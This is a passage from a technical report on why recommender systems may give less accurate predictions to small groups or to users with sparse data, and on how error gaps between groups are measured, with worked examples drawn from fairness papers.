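Small groups can also get poor predictions when there is no noise and everyone's preferences are fully known. For example, suppose a system has 100 users and 50 items. Eighty users like the same 40 items, and the other 20 users like the remaining 10. A matrix with a 1 for every like and a 0 everywhere else has two blocks of ones, one with 3,200 cells and the other with 200.

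Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a list of user weights by a list of item weights. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, and the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared matrix entries. Here each block is one pattern, with a singular value of √(80 × 40) ≈ 56.6 for the larger block and √(20 × 10) ≈ 14.1 for the smaller one.

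The number of patterns a factorization model can store equals the length of its vectors. A model with vectors of length one can store only one pattern, and it minimises total squared error by keeping the larger block, which holds the majority's preferences. It reproduces those preferences perfectly and predicts 0 for the minority on every item. The overall score still looks good because the model loses only 200 of the 3,400 units of squared signal, or 5.9%.

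The smaller pattern is weak partly because the group has few members and partly because each likes few items. If the 20 users liked 40 items of their own instead of 10, their pattern's singular value would rise to 28.3 and its share of the squared signal to 20%, but a model with room for one pattern would still drop it.

With vectors of length two, the model would recover both groups perfectly. Real models use longer vectors (Salakhutdinov and Mnih used 10 and 30 factors), but real majorities also have many patterns of taste. Suppose the 80 majority users were four sets of 20, each liking a different 10 of the 40 items. All five sets would then have a singular value of 14.1, and the model would be no more likely to drop the minority than any one of the majority sets. A group is at risk when the vectors are too short to represent every pattern and its own pattern is weaker than the others.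 This can happen to people with a niche taste within a large demographic group as well as to a small demographic group.

Missing data makes the problem worse, because a model has to distinguish real patterns from accidental ones. *Matrix Estimation for Individual Fairness* (Zhang, Cen and Shah, 2023) analyses a method called singular value thresholding. It fills the missing cells of a matrix with zeros, breaks the matrix into patterns, and discards every pattern whose singular value is below a cut-off. One standard cut-off is slightly above 2√(*Np*), where *N* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is larger, and *p* is the share of observed cells.

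If the example is ten times larger in each direction, 800 users like 400 items and 200 users like another 100. The singular values of the complete matrix are then about 566 and 141. If the system observes a random 4% of the cells, these fall to roughly 23 and 6. The cut-off is about 13, so the method keeps the majority's pattern and discards the minority's as noise.

As the share of observed cells, *p*, falls, the singular values shrink in proportion to *p*, but the cut-off shrinks only in proportion to its square root, so the weakest patterns are lost first. In this example, the system can detect the majority's pattern if it observes more than about 1% of the cells, but it must observe about 20% to detect the minority's. If the numbers of users and items both grow tenfold, both thresholds fall tenfold, so a minority that makes up the same share of users is easier to detect on a larger service.

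Zhang and colleagues point out that when there is little data per person, this method smooths its estimates across people and treats them largely alike. They note that some might see this as fairer than distinguishing between people based on unreliable data. In the block example, however, treating people alike would mean giving the minority the majority's recommendations.

### A theorem about majorities and minorities

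Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove a general version of the block example in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*. They define a majority-minority matrix as a matrix of preferences with two groups of users, each with its own set of items, where each group gives a value of 0 to every item in the other group's set. Tastes may vary within each group's own set. The recommender keeps only patterns with singular values above a limit, which represents how much it can learn. It then shows each user the item with the highest estimated value, breaking ties in favour of popular items.

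If the limit falls between the strongest minority pattern and the weakest majority pattern, every majority user receives a favourite item and every minority user receives a popular item worth 0 to them. In the block example, any limit between 14.1 and 56.6 has this effect. The minority's estimated values are all 0, so every item ties and the system breaks the tie by popularity.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The groups must have no tastes in common, and even the weakest majority pattern must be stronger than the strongest minority pattern. The version of the example with four sets of majority users breaks the second assumption because all the singular values are equal. Fedorova and colleagues give similar results for groups whose tastes partly overlap.

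A related proof covers a system that sees only some of the ratings and looks for the simplest matrix consistent with them, meaning the one with the fewest patterns. If the system has seen no positive ratings by minority users for minority items, then of the simplest matrices, the one with the fewest non-zero entries sets all minority items to 0 for everyone. In a small matrix, missing very few cells can cause this. In one example with 100 cells, the outcome depends on two of them.

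Fedorova and colleagues also trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, using data from the book-review site Goodreads. The data did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the model still recommended mostly popular books to readers who preferred niche ones. This suggests that the problem is not limited to matrix factorization. However, the experiment compared readers with different tastes, not different demographic groups. The paper's main subject is whether other users can correct the problem by deliberately interacting with niche items.

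### A bound on the worst-predicted row

Theorems about filling in incomplete matrices often put an upper limit on the average error over the whole matrix. That average can be low even when every prediction for one person is badly wrong, because one person's row barely affects the average of thousands. *Improved Guarantees for Heterogeneous Treatment-Effect Estimation via Matrix Completion* (Mehrotra, Vu and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a limit on the error of the worst-predicted row.

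Their subject is causal inference, the estimation of what an action causes. One of their examples is HeartSteps, a trial that randomized whether 44 participants' phones prompted them to move at up to five points a day. The matrix has a row for each participant and a column for each point in time, and each cell holds the effect of a prompt on that person at that time. Researchers see what happened with a prompt or without one, but never both, so they have to fill in the missing outcomes.

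Let *q* be the smallest share of outcomes observed for any row, taking the prompted and unprompted outcomes separately. With *n* rows and *m* columns, and with observations spread evenly within each row, the limit on the worst row's root mean squared error is roughly proportional to:

√((1/*q*) × (1/*n* + *n*/*m*²))

All else equal, halving *q* raises the limit by about 41%, and quartering it doubles the limit. In the regression argument, the estimation part of the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so its square root shrinks at the same rate as the limit. Uneven observations within a row, which correspond to observation bias, also raise the limit.

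The limit also rises if the matrix has a pattern that only a few rows share. In the block example, the multiplier is about 2.2 when the minority makes up 20% of users, and it would be 10 if the minority made up only 1%. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee for small groups with distinct tastes, as well as for people with few observations.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. A higher bound for sparse data therefore does not prove that people with sparse data get worse predictions. The theorem also assumes that the matrix has only a few strong patterns, that the noise is independent and bounded, and that chance determines which outcomes researchers see. The last assumption is reasonable for a randomized trial, but less so for a recommender, where people choose what to watch and rate.

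### What groups can learn from each other

The regression argument depends on how much data each person has, and the block example on how much each group has. Data from other groups can also help. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, combine the group's own data and the total data in a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of training data:

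group's error ≈ *a* × (group's records)^−*p* + *b* × (all records)^−*s* + floor

The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. The second term shrinks as the total amount of data grows, whichever group it comes from. The floor is the error that remains with unlimited data. Each group can have its own values of *a*, *b* and the floor.

Rolf and colleagues derive a formula for each group's expected squared error in a regression where two groups share the same *d* coefficients but have different average outcomes. The error is about σ² × (1 + 1/(group's records) + *d*/(all records)), where σ² is the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.8, 10 shared coefficients, 900 majority records and 100 minority records, the error is about 0.809 for the majority and 0.816 for the minority. A separate model trained on only the 100 minority records would have an error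 of about 0.888. In this example, including the majority's data removes most of the extra error that comes from being a small group.

They also fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on samples of different sizes and mixtures. One task was to predict the star rating of a Goodreads review, with history and fantasy books as the two groups. The total number of reviews mattered far more than the number from each genre. According to the fitted formula for history, increasing the number of history reviews from 5,000 to 10,000 out of a total of 20,000 would reduce the average error by less than 0.001 stars. Doubling the total to 40,000 without adding history reviews would reduce it by about 0.036 stars.

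The pattern differed in other datasets. When a model classified pictures by whether they showed things that travel by air or by land, its error on animals depended almost entirely on how many animal pictures it had trained on, and the same was true of vehicles. In a skin cancer dataset, data from older patients improved predictions for patients under 55, but data from the younger group hardly helped with older patients. The fitted numbers are also unstable. For fantasy books, the statistical uncertainty in the estimate behind the genre-specific term is larger than the estimate itself. The fits are therefore more useful as evidence that datasets differ than as a guide to how much data a group needs.

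Rolf and colleagues found that telling a model which group each record belongs to could increase errors for groups with very little data, probably because the model then had to learn separate group effects from only a few records.

The formula includes the number of records from a group but not the number of people they came from, which also matters for recommenders. Ten people with 100 ratings each and 100 people with 10 ratings each both supply 1,000 records. Item vectors might be equally accurate in both cases, but user vectors would be much less accurate in the second, because each person's vector depends mainly on that person's own ratings.

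### When less data does not mean more error

The block argument is weaker when the two groups share some tastes, which they did not in the original example. Suppose the 20 minority users like 20 of the majority's 40 items as well as their own 10. For a minority user, a model with room for one pattern now predicts about 0.60 for the items both groups like, 0.52 for those only the majority likes, and 0.07 for those only the minority likes. The user likes all of the top 20 items on the resulting list, so the model can look fair under a ranking metric limited to short lists. It can look unfair under a metric that measures prediction error or covers the whole list, because the predicted values are far from the true ones and the 10 items only the minority likes are at the bottom.

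Short profiles can also hold more information than their ratings alone, because the choice of what to rate is informative. Salakhutdinov and Mnih took 50,000 extra Netflix users, discarded their ratings and kept only the lists of films they had rated. A version of their model that used these lists had an RMSE of 1.051 stars, compared with 1.073 for predicting each film's average. The model had learned from other people's ratings what such choices imply.

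Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied image and text classifiers, which convert each input into a list of numbers called its internal representation. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, they propose that a group's share of the data matters more when the groups' representations are further apart. If two groups' representations are similar, the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. They prove that if only the model's final layer is retrained, a small distance between the groups limits how much a group's accuracy can depend on its share of the data.

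One study tested how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy by retraining classifiers on sets of the same size in which that share ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its retraining set included any. A model that detected skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if its retraining set included no pictures from that source. A group's scarcity in the original training data did not reliably predict how much the group would benefit from additional data.

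These classifiers had trained on a random sample of the full dataset before the retraining, so a share of 0% doesn't mean the model had never trained on data from the group. Recommenders also differ from classifiers because they must learn a separate vector for each person. The closest equivalent in a recommender would be two groups whose user vectors cover the same range of tastes. Predictions for the smaller group could then rely on item vectors learned mostly from the majority, and would lose accuracy mainly for members with short profiles.

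Finally, some groups are easier to predict than others. The regression argument so far has used the same noise variance for everyone, but people may differ in how consistently they rate and in how well the factors describe their tastes. With 10 factors, someone with 40 ratings and a noise variance of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for someone with 80 ratings and a noise variance of 0.8. A noise variance 10% lower would be enough to cancel the disadvantage of having 40 ratings instead of 80.

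The more ratings users have, the smaller the difference in rating noise needed to reverse a gap in prediction error between groups. If everyone in MovieLens 1M had the average number of ratings for their gender, about 1% less noise in women's ratings would offset the effect of their having fewer ratings. A group with less data can therefore have larger, equal or smaller errors than other groups, even if more data would improve predictions for each of its members.

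## How is the difference in error between groups measured?

Researchers have to measure the difference in error between groups because theory alone can't show whether a group with less data gets worse predictions on a real service. The result can depend on which metric they use, which records they hold out for testing, and how many members of each group they test.

### Errors in predicted ratings

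Yao and Huang propose four measures for systems that predict ratings. All four start with each group's average error on one item. For the women who rated a film, the average error *w* is their average predicted rating minus their average actual rating, and *m* is the same figure for men. A negative value means that the predictions are too low. Each measure compares *w* and *m* for every item and then averages the results over the items:

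- value unfairness = average of |*w* − *m*|
- absolute unfairness = average of | |*w*| − |*m*| |
- underestimation unfairness = average of |max(0, −*w*) − max(0, −*m*)|
- overestimation unfairness = average of |max(0, *w*) − max(0, *m*)|

Suppose a course recommender's predictions are 0.5 points too low for women and 0.5 points too high for men on every course. Value unfairness is 1.0 because the errors differ by one point, while absolute unfairness is 0 because the errors are the same size. The table compares this case with two others.

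| Average error for women and men | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 and −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute unfairness alone would not reveal the problem in the first case, where women may never see courses they would enjoy and men see too many they wouldn't. Yao and Huang consider underestimation most important where missing a recommendation is harmful, as when a strong student never hears about a suitable subject. Overestimation matters more where people spend a lot of time checking poor recommendations.

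The formulas imply that value unfairness is the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness. They also imply that absolute unfairness can never be larger than value unfairness, which contradicts Yao and Huang's suggestion that absolute unfairness could be high and value unfairness low if predictions were off by two points in either direction for women and by at most one point for men.

All four measures average the errors within each group before comparing groups, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a film's predictions are one star too high for half the women and one star too low for the other half, *w* is 0. The random errors a model makes when it estimates tastes from short profiles therefore mostly cancel. If a model pulls a minority's predictions towards the majority's tastes, its errors tend to be in the same direction for the whole minority, so they remain in the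 average. Comparing the two groups' RMSEs would pick up both kinds of error.

The measures also require ratings from both groups for every item. In the Last.fm sample described earlier, nearly 29% of the tracks have listeners of only one gender, so researchers could not calculate these measures for those tracks.

### Why equal average predictions are a poor target

An older approach compares the average prediction for each group, regardless of whether the predictions are right. Yao and Huang call the difference between these averages non-parity. The measure comes from demographic parity, the idea that a system should give favourable decisions to the same share of every group. Kamishima and colleagues had earlier used this difference as a penalty when training recommenders.

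Equal average predictions make sense only if the groups have the same preferences on average. In Yao and Huang's figures for MovieLens 1M, women give musicals an average of 3.79 stars and men 3.58. A model that predicted all these ratings perfectly would have a non-parity of 0.21 stars for musicals. It could reduce non-parity to zero by predicting an average of about 3.69 for both groups, which is 0.1 stars too low for women and 0.1 too high for men. If the gap between women's and men's average ratings were the same for every musical, this change would raise value unfairness from 0 to 0.21.

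Non-parity can also miss real problems. When Yao and Huang introduced population imbalance into their simulated course data, prediction error and all four of their measures rose, but non-parity hardly changed. Non-parity rose sharply when they introduced observation bias, but in that setting women and men had rated different kinds of course, so even their actual ratings would have had different averages.

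### Gaps in ranking accuracy

For systems that produce ranked lists, Melchiorre and colleagues define a measure called RecGap. It works with any score that researchers can calculate for each user, such as recall or NDCG:

RecGap = average, over all pairs of groups, of |one group's average score − the other group's average score|

With two groups, RecGap is the absolute difference between their average scores. If average recall is 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, RecGap is 0.2. With three age groups scoring 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the pairwise gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so RecGap is their average, about 0.13. Because RecGap has no sign, readers also need the group averages to see which group is worse off.

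Melchiorre and colleagues also define a compounding factor, which compares each group's share of users with its share of the total score. In their example, men are 80% of the users but receive 85% of all the NDCG points, so the recommender has amplified the imbalance in the population. The factor summarises the difference between the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

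compounding factor = sum over groups of (share of users) × ln(share of users / share of score)

Here it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.85) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.15), or about 0.009. (Melchiorre and colleagues print 0.0101 for this example, but natural logarithms give 0.0090.)

The factor is hard to interpret on its own, partly because it is positive whichever group the recommender favours. If women were 20% of the users and received 25% of the points, it would be 0.007. The factor also depends on the groups' sizes. In the original example, men's average NDCG is 42% higher than women's. With the same ratio, the factor would be 0.015 if the groups were equally large, but only 0.001 if women were 2% of the users. A large disadvantage for a very small group therefore produces a factor close to zero.

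### How the choice of metric can reverse the result

Researchers often test a recommender by hiding a fixed share of each person's records, so groups with less data usually have fewer test items. This affects precision and recall in opposite ways. The next table compares two users who each get ten recommendations.

| | 100 hidden items, 5 hits | 4 hidden items, 1 hit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.10 |
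| Highest possible precision | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Highest possible recall | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The system's precision is five times as high for the user with more data, but its recall is five times as high for the user with less data.

Neither precision nor recall isolates how well the model has learned each person's tastes. Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 items and the system picks ten at random. On average, its list would contain one of the first user's 100 hidden items and 0.04 of the second user's four, which gives expected precisions of 0.1 and 0.004. Expected precision is therefore higher for people with more hidden items even if the model has learned nothing. Expected recall would be 0.01 for both users. But a list of ten can contain at most ten of the first user's 100 hidden items, so that user's recall can't exceed 0.1, however good the model is.

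In *More Is Less*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2023) found that the difference in accuracy between users with many interactions (data-rich) and users with few (data-poor) depended on the metric. They trained six recommenders on ten public datasets covering films, books, local businesses, Pinterest images and five kinds of Amazon product. They hid a fifth of each user's interactions for testing and divided the users into ten equal groups by number of interactions. Precision was consistently higher for data-rich users. Recall was higher for data-poor users on MovieLens 1M and roughly level on Pinterest. Mean average precision, which gives more credit for hits near the top of the list, differed little between groups on most datasets but was higher for data-rich users on the two MovieLens datasets.

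To save computation, evaluators often rank a user's hidden items against a random sample of other items instead of the whole catalogue. This makes recall results more favourable to data-poor users. Xuan and colleagues sampled 99 other items for each hidden one. Pinterest has 9,916 items, so a user with four hidden items gets a ranking of only 400 candidates, which makes hits much easier. A user with 100 hidden items would need a sample larger than the rest of the catalogue, so the test gets no easier. With sampling, recall on Pinterest was noticeably higher for data-poor users.

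Xuan and colleagues conclude that, measured by recall, users are likely to get worse recommendations as they accumulate data. But their experiments compare different people at one time, and much of the difference comes from how recall is calculated. Someone whose recall falls as their profile grows may still be getting more useful recommendations.

The same problem affects comparisons between demographic groups. Melchiorre and colleagues hid a fifth of each test user's tracks, which is about 20 tracks for the average woman in their sample and 31 for the average man. With ten recommendations per user, ordinary recall could not exceed about 0.50 for her or 0.33 for him. To avoid this ceiling, they divided the number of hits by ten, or by the number of hidden tracks if there were fewer than ten. But for anyone with at least ten hidden tracks, this version of recall is identical to precision.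 Men could therefore score higher partly because they had more hidden tracks that the system could hit.

### Old records and the timing of the test

One way to avoid this problem is to hide the same number of items for every user. In *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hid only each user's last interaction and still found lower accuracy for users with more interactions. They tested five recommenders on four datasets, each covering ten years, and split the users in half by number of interactions. In the MovieLens data, the heavier users averaged 505 interactions and the lighter users 61.

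On three datasets, all five recommenders were more likely to place the hidden item in the top ten for lighter users. On the fourth, Amazon electronics, the three recommenders that ignore the order of a user's interactions also did better for lighter users, but the two that use it did better for heavier users. Every user had exactly one hidden item, so recall's denominator was the same for everyone and can't explain these results.

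Ji and colleagues suggest that long profiles contain outdated records. A model that gives a film someone liked eight years ago the same weight as one they liked last week may predict that person's current preferences poorly. In support of this, the researchers found that all five recommenders were more accurate for people whose previous interaction was recent.

Another reason for caution is that a new user's last film in MovieLens may be easy to predict because it comes from the same sitting as the rest of the profile. This would make short profiles look better without showing that having less data helps. Among the half of users with the most recent previous rating, that rating came an average of about 14 seconds before the hidden one, so these people were rating one film after another. Among the half with the shortest histories, the first rating came an average of 3.3 days before the hidden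 one, compared with 909 days for the other half.

Xuan and colleagues describe the dispute differently, attributing to Ji and colleagues the view that the surprising result comes from splitting the data without regard to time. Such a split causes data leakage, in which a model trains on events that happened after the one it has to predict. Ji and colleagues do warn about leakage, but they limited it by testing one year at a time and training on nothing later than that year. Their main explanation is the outdated records. The way recall is calculated can lower heavy users' scores when a test hides many items, and outdated records can lower them when it hides only the latest, so the two explanations are compatible.

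Rampisela notes that recent work recommends splitting everyone's data at a single date, which prevents leakage. However, many users have no records on one side of the date. In *Stairway to Fairness*, a date split and the accompanying filters reduced the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M to 620 test users. Dividing these users by gender, age and occupation produced 12 groups, the smallest of which had two people.

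### Chance differences in small groups

The average score of a small group can be far from its true value by chance. Suppose two groups have the same true average NDCG and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. This is realistic: for one language model used as a recommender in *Stairway to Fairness*, the standard deviation was 0.33 on films and 0.38 on music. If a test includes 50 members of one group and 5,000 of the other, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is:

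0.3 × √(1/50 + 1/5,000) ≈ 0.043

Even if the true gap is zero, the expected absolute value of the measured gap is about 0.034, because a normally distributed difference centered on zero has an expected size of about 0.8 times its standard deviation. Testing more people from the larger group would hardly change this, because nearly all the noise comes from the group of 50. With 500 people in the smaller group, the expected gap would fall to 0.011. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,800 people from the smaller group, even if the other group were unlimited.

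A study that reports only absolute gaps in error will tend to find larger gaps for smaller groups, whether or not the recommender serves them worse. This is a particular problem for research on sparse data, because groups with little data often have few members.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, including the range between the best-served and worst-served groups, the average deviation from the mean, and the variance between groups. In one simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups. An attribute with many values, such as country, can therefore look like a larger source of unfairness than gender even if the true differences are the same.

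For the variance between groups, the expected bias equals the average of the groups' sampling variances. A group's sampling variance is the squared standard error of its average, so researchers can estimate the bias and subtract it. With two groups, the correction is:

corrected gap² = observed gap² − sampling variance of group 1 − sampling variance of group 2

In the example, the sampling variances are 0.3²/50 = 0.0018 and 0.3²/5,000 = 0.00002. An observed gap of 0.06 has a square of 0.0036, which the correction reduces to about 0.0018, corresponding to a gap of 0.042. For an observed gap of 0.034, the corrected square is negative, and Lum and colleagues would set it to zero.

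Researchers often estimate a margin of error with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the original one and recalculates the result each time. This resampling adds to the sampling noise already in the data, so the correction above is no longer enough. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. They tested this double correction on 100 simulated groups of equal size and true accuracy. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time never contained it with no correction or a single one, but contained it 99.7% of the time with the double correction.

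The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its accuracy across five racial groups and eight age bands. The smallest age band was 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The share of high earners the model correctly identified appeared to differ by race and by age before correction, but after the double correction the data were consistent with no difference by race or age.

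Tests of recommenders can have the same problem. In *Stairway to Fairness*, the language model with the most even results had an average NDCG of 0.23, and its average for the best-served of the 12 MovieLens groups was 0.19 higher than for the worst-served. Chance could explain this gap, because the F statistic, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them, was 0.47, and chance alone would produce a value of about 1. The study also found that recommendations became less fair as the researchers combined more attributes to form groups. Smaller and more numerous groups would produce at least part of that trend by chance.

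Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise, but it would also exclude the people such a study is most likely to be about. Studies can instead include every group and report its size, the direction of the gap and a margin of error, so that readers can judge the evidence.

### Gaps hidden within categories

A gap of zero between groups can hide large differences in how well the system serves them on particular kinds of item. Suppose a job site's average NDCG is 0.30 for both women and men. For women, 0.10 of that comes from managerial jobs and 0.20 from administrative jobs, while for men 0.20 comes from managerial jobs and 0.10 from administrative jobs. The site then serves women worse than men on managerial jobs and better on administrative jobs, even though their averages are equal.

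Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, call equal total scores between groups "utility parity" and equal scores within every category "conditional utility parity". Conditional utility parity guarantees utility parity because the category scores add up to the total. The researchers demonstrated the difference on a simulated job site with 8,000 users and 300 job offers. Women and men had the same true interests, but the training records had observation bias: they omitted some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative jobs. As the researchers increased the share of missing records, the gaps in both categories grew while the overall gap stayed close to zero, so a single average per group did not reveal the bias.

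A gap between groups within a category can reflect differences in interest as well as in quality of service. A group's points from science fiction, for instance, depend partly on how many of its members like science fiction. Taturyan and colleagues offer an alternative measure that includes only people interested in a category and compares their score with the best possible score for that category. However, these scores no longer add up to the total, so equality in every category would not guarantee equality overall. Dividing the results by category also gives researchers more gaps to compare, and the largest of several noisy gaps is likely to be an overestimate.

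Taturyan and colleagues also interpret the gap as a measure of how much a service's average quality depends on who uses it. If average NDCG is 0.20 for women and 0.24 for men, raising women's share of users from 20% to 50% would lower the overall average from 0.232 to 0.220.

### Scores that are hard to interpret

Researchers have proposed many other fairness measures, often without checking how they behave. In a thesis submitted in 2025 and posted online in 2026, Rampisela describes several of their flaws. Some measures have no known upper limit, so it is unclear whether a score of 50 is good or bad. Others are sometimes undefined because they involve division by zero. Two measures that both run from 0 to 1 can also score the same set of recommenders very differently. One might give scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1, giving opposite impressions of how fair the recommenders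 are. Most of the flaws she demonstrates are in measures of how often a system shows each item, but some also affect comparisons between groups of users.

*Stairway to Fairness* includes a measure called generalised cross entropy, for which a lower score is fairer. On MovieLens, one language model scored 0.03 and another about 660. The second score is probably so high because a very small group had an average NDCG of zero or close to it. If so, a few people could have determined the result.

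Absolute gaps can also make a poor recommender look fair. In the same study, one model that recommended job titles had an average NDCG of just 0.025. The standard deviation between its group averages was only 0.023, less than half the lowest figure for any model on MovieLens. Its Gini index, which measures inequality relative to the average and runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1, was 0.83, compared with 0.13 for the fairest model on MovieLens. The groups' scores were close in absolute terms mainly because almost nobody got a useful recommendation. However, a relative measure can make tiny differences between very low scores look like a large inequality.

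### When group labels are missing

Comparing error between groups requires knowing which group each user belongs to, but many datasets, like the full Last.fm one, lack labels for a large share of users. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys methods for such cases. It describes how researchers infer missing labels from other information and notes that this can introduce error.

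Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose women are 25% of users and have an average NDCG of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for men, and a program that guesses gender mislabels a random 20% of each group. Because there are three times as many men as women, 43% of the users labeled as women are men. The average NDCG is then 0.217 for users labeled as women and 0.237 for users labeled as men, so the measured gap is half the true one. The same error rate shrinks the measured gap less when the groups are equally large, in which case it would be 60% of the true one.

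Errors in labelling people's groups may not be random. If a program guesses gender from listening habits, the women it mislabels will mostly be those whose tastes resemble men's. A recommender trained mainly on men's data may serve those women better than other women, so mislabelling them would make it look worse for women on average than it is. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines methods that estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, for instance from surname and address. These probabilities can be much less accurate for the smallest groups, and the estimated gap between groups can be substantially wrong when the probabilities don't match the groups' true shares of the population.

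A program that infers demographic labels accurately on one dataset may fail on another with a different mix of people. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, address this by estimating each group's overall share directly instead of counting individual guesses. Their method was more accurate than existing ones, but it measures how groups of items are represented in rankings. Comparing recommendation accuracy between groups of users would also require estimating how well the system serves each group.

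Another option is to measure inequality between individual users, which requires no group labels. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, partly because group averages can hide differences between individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, the fairest model on MovieLens had a Gini index of 0.13 between groups but 0.71 between individuals. Much of the individual inequality comes from the test itself, since 62% of users had no hits in their top ten and so scored zero.

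These individual measures can't replace group comparisons. In *Stairway to Fairness*, no individual measure consistently ranked the models in the same order as any group measure. The Gini index did identify the same model as fairest for groups and for individuals on all three datasets, so it could help a service without labels choose between models, but it would not show which group was worse off or by how much.

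## What happens when researchers change only the amount or balance of the data?

Real groups differ in their tastes and habits as well as in how much data they leave, so researchers can't tell what causes an error gap just by measuring it on a live service. They can get closer to the cause by changing the data themselves, either by simulating users whose true preferences they know or by deleting part of a real dataset and retraining the recommender.

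### A simulated course recommender

Yao and Huang simulated a recommender with 400 students, half of them women, and 300 courses. Students rate a course +1 if they like it and −1 if they don't. Each set of three percentages in the table is for courses that appeal mostly to women, science courses, and courses that appeal mostly to men, in that order.

| Type of student | Chance of liking a course | Chance of having rated it (biased) | Share of students (biased) |
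|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no taste for science | 80 / 20 / 20% | 60 / 20 / 10% | 40% |
| Woman, enjoys science | 80 / 80 / 20% | 30 / 40 / 20% | 10% |
| Man, enjoys science | 20 / 80 / 80% | 10 / 30 / 50% | 40% |
| Man, no taste for science | 20 / 20 / 80% | 5 / 50 / 35% | 10% |

Yao and Huang trained a matrix factorization model, with vectors of length two, under four conditions:

- **Uniform:** each type makes up a quarter of the students, and every student has a 40% chance of having rated any course.
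- **Biased observation:** the types are equally common, but the chances of having rated a course are those in the table.
- **Biased population:** the types have the shares in the table, and every chance of having rated a course is 40%.
- **Both biases:** the shares and the chances both come from the table.

They then tested the predictions for courses that each student had not rated. This is possible only with simulated data, where the true expected rating is known. Here it is +0.6 when a student has an 80% chance of liking a course and −0.6 when the chance is 20%.

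Averaged over five runs, squared error was lowest in the uniform condition, higher with biased observation, higher still with a biased population, and highest with both. All four of Yao and Huang's unfairness measures rose in the same order. Every recorded rating was truthful, so the errors came from which students and which ratings the data included.

Truthful ratings can mislead a model when they come from an unrepresentative set of courses. If the three kinds of course are equally numerous, women who don't like science like 40% of the catalogue. With biased observation, however, they like 60% of the courses they have rated, because they mostly rate the kind they enjoy. A model trained on those ratings will tend to overestimate how much they would like the other courses. This may be why, with both biases, overestimation unfairness was 0.544 and underestimation unfairness only 0.107.

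Squared error with both biases was 0.317, which is poor, since predicting 0 for every student and course would give 0.36. Adding a fairness penalty to the training cut the error to 0.130 on the same data, so the high error depended on how the model was trained as well as on the imbalance.

One of the published tables probably contains a misprint. In the version above, men who dislike science rate science courses more often than men who enjoy it. *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017), a workshop version of the paper, lists those two rows of rating probabilities in the opposite order, which seems more natural, but reports identical results.

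### What the simulation leaves out

Because there are equal numbers of each kind of course, women and men have the same amount of data on average in all four conditions. The simulation therefore tests the balance of the data within each gender, but does not directly test the effect of one gender having fewer members or shorter profiles.

Students have rated 40% of the courses (about 120) under uniform observation but only 30% (about 90) under biased observation. Some of the extra error with biased observation could come from this loss of data. But the loss can't explain the larger errors with the biased population, because the amount of data didn't fall in that case.

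The simulated tastes are also unusually simple and opposed. Women with no taste for science and men who enjoy it have opposite preferences for all three kinds of course, and the other two types are also opposites of each other. Vectors of length two are therefore enough to represent everyone's true preferences, so the errors can't come from a shortage of factors, as they did in the earlier example of a model that drops a minority's pattern. Real tastes need more factors and real matrices are far emptier, so a real service could have too few factors as well as too little data.

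Finally, the unfairness measures compare women with men. Yao and Huang don't report errors for each type of student, so their results don't show whether the rare types, such as women who enjoy science, received the worst predictions.

### Uneven ratings compared with different tastes

Cho, Choi and Suh (2022), in *Equal Experience in Recommender Systems*, ran a similar simulation with 300 male students, 300 female students and 400 subjects, half science and half literature. Each gender had ten sets of tastes, and each student got one of their gender's sets at random.

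They borrow the term "population imbalance" from Yao and Huang but use it to mean a difference between women's and men's true preferences, so the two papers' findings on "population imbalance" are about different things.

Cho and colleagues varied observation bias and taste separately. In the table, "own" subjects are science for men and literature for women, and "other" subjects are the reverse.

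| Chance of having rated own / other subjects | Chance of liking own / other subjects | RMSE | Value unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 3% | 40 / 40% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 20 / 2% | 40 / 40% | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 20 / 1% | 40 / 40% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 20 / 20% | 40 / 30% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 20 / 20% | 40 / 20% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 20 / 20% | 40 / 10% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

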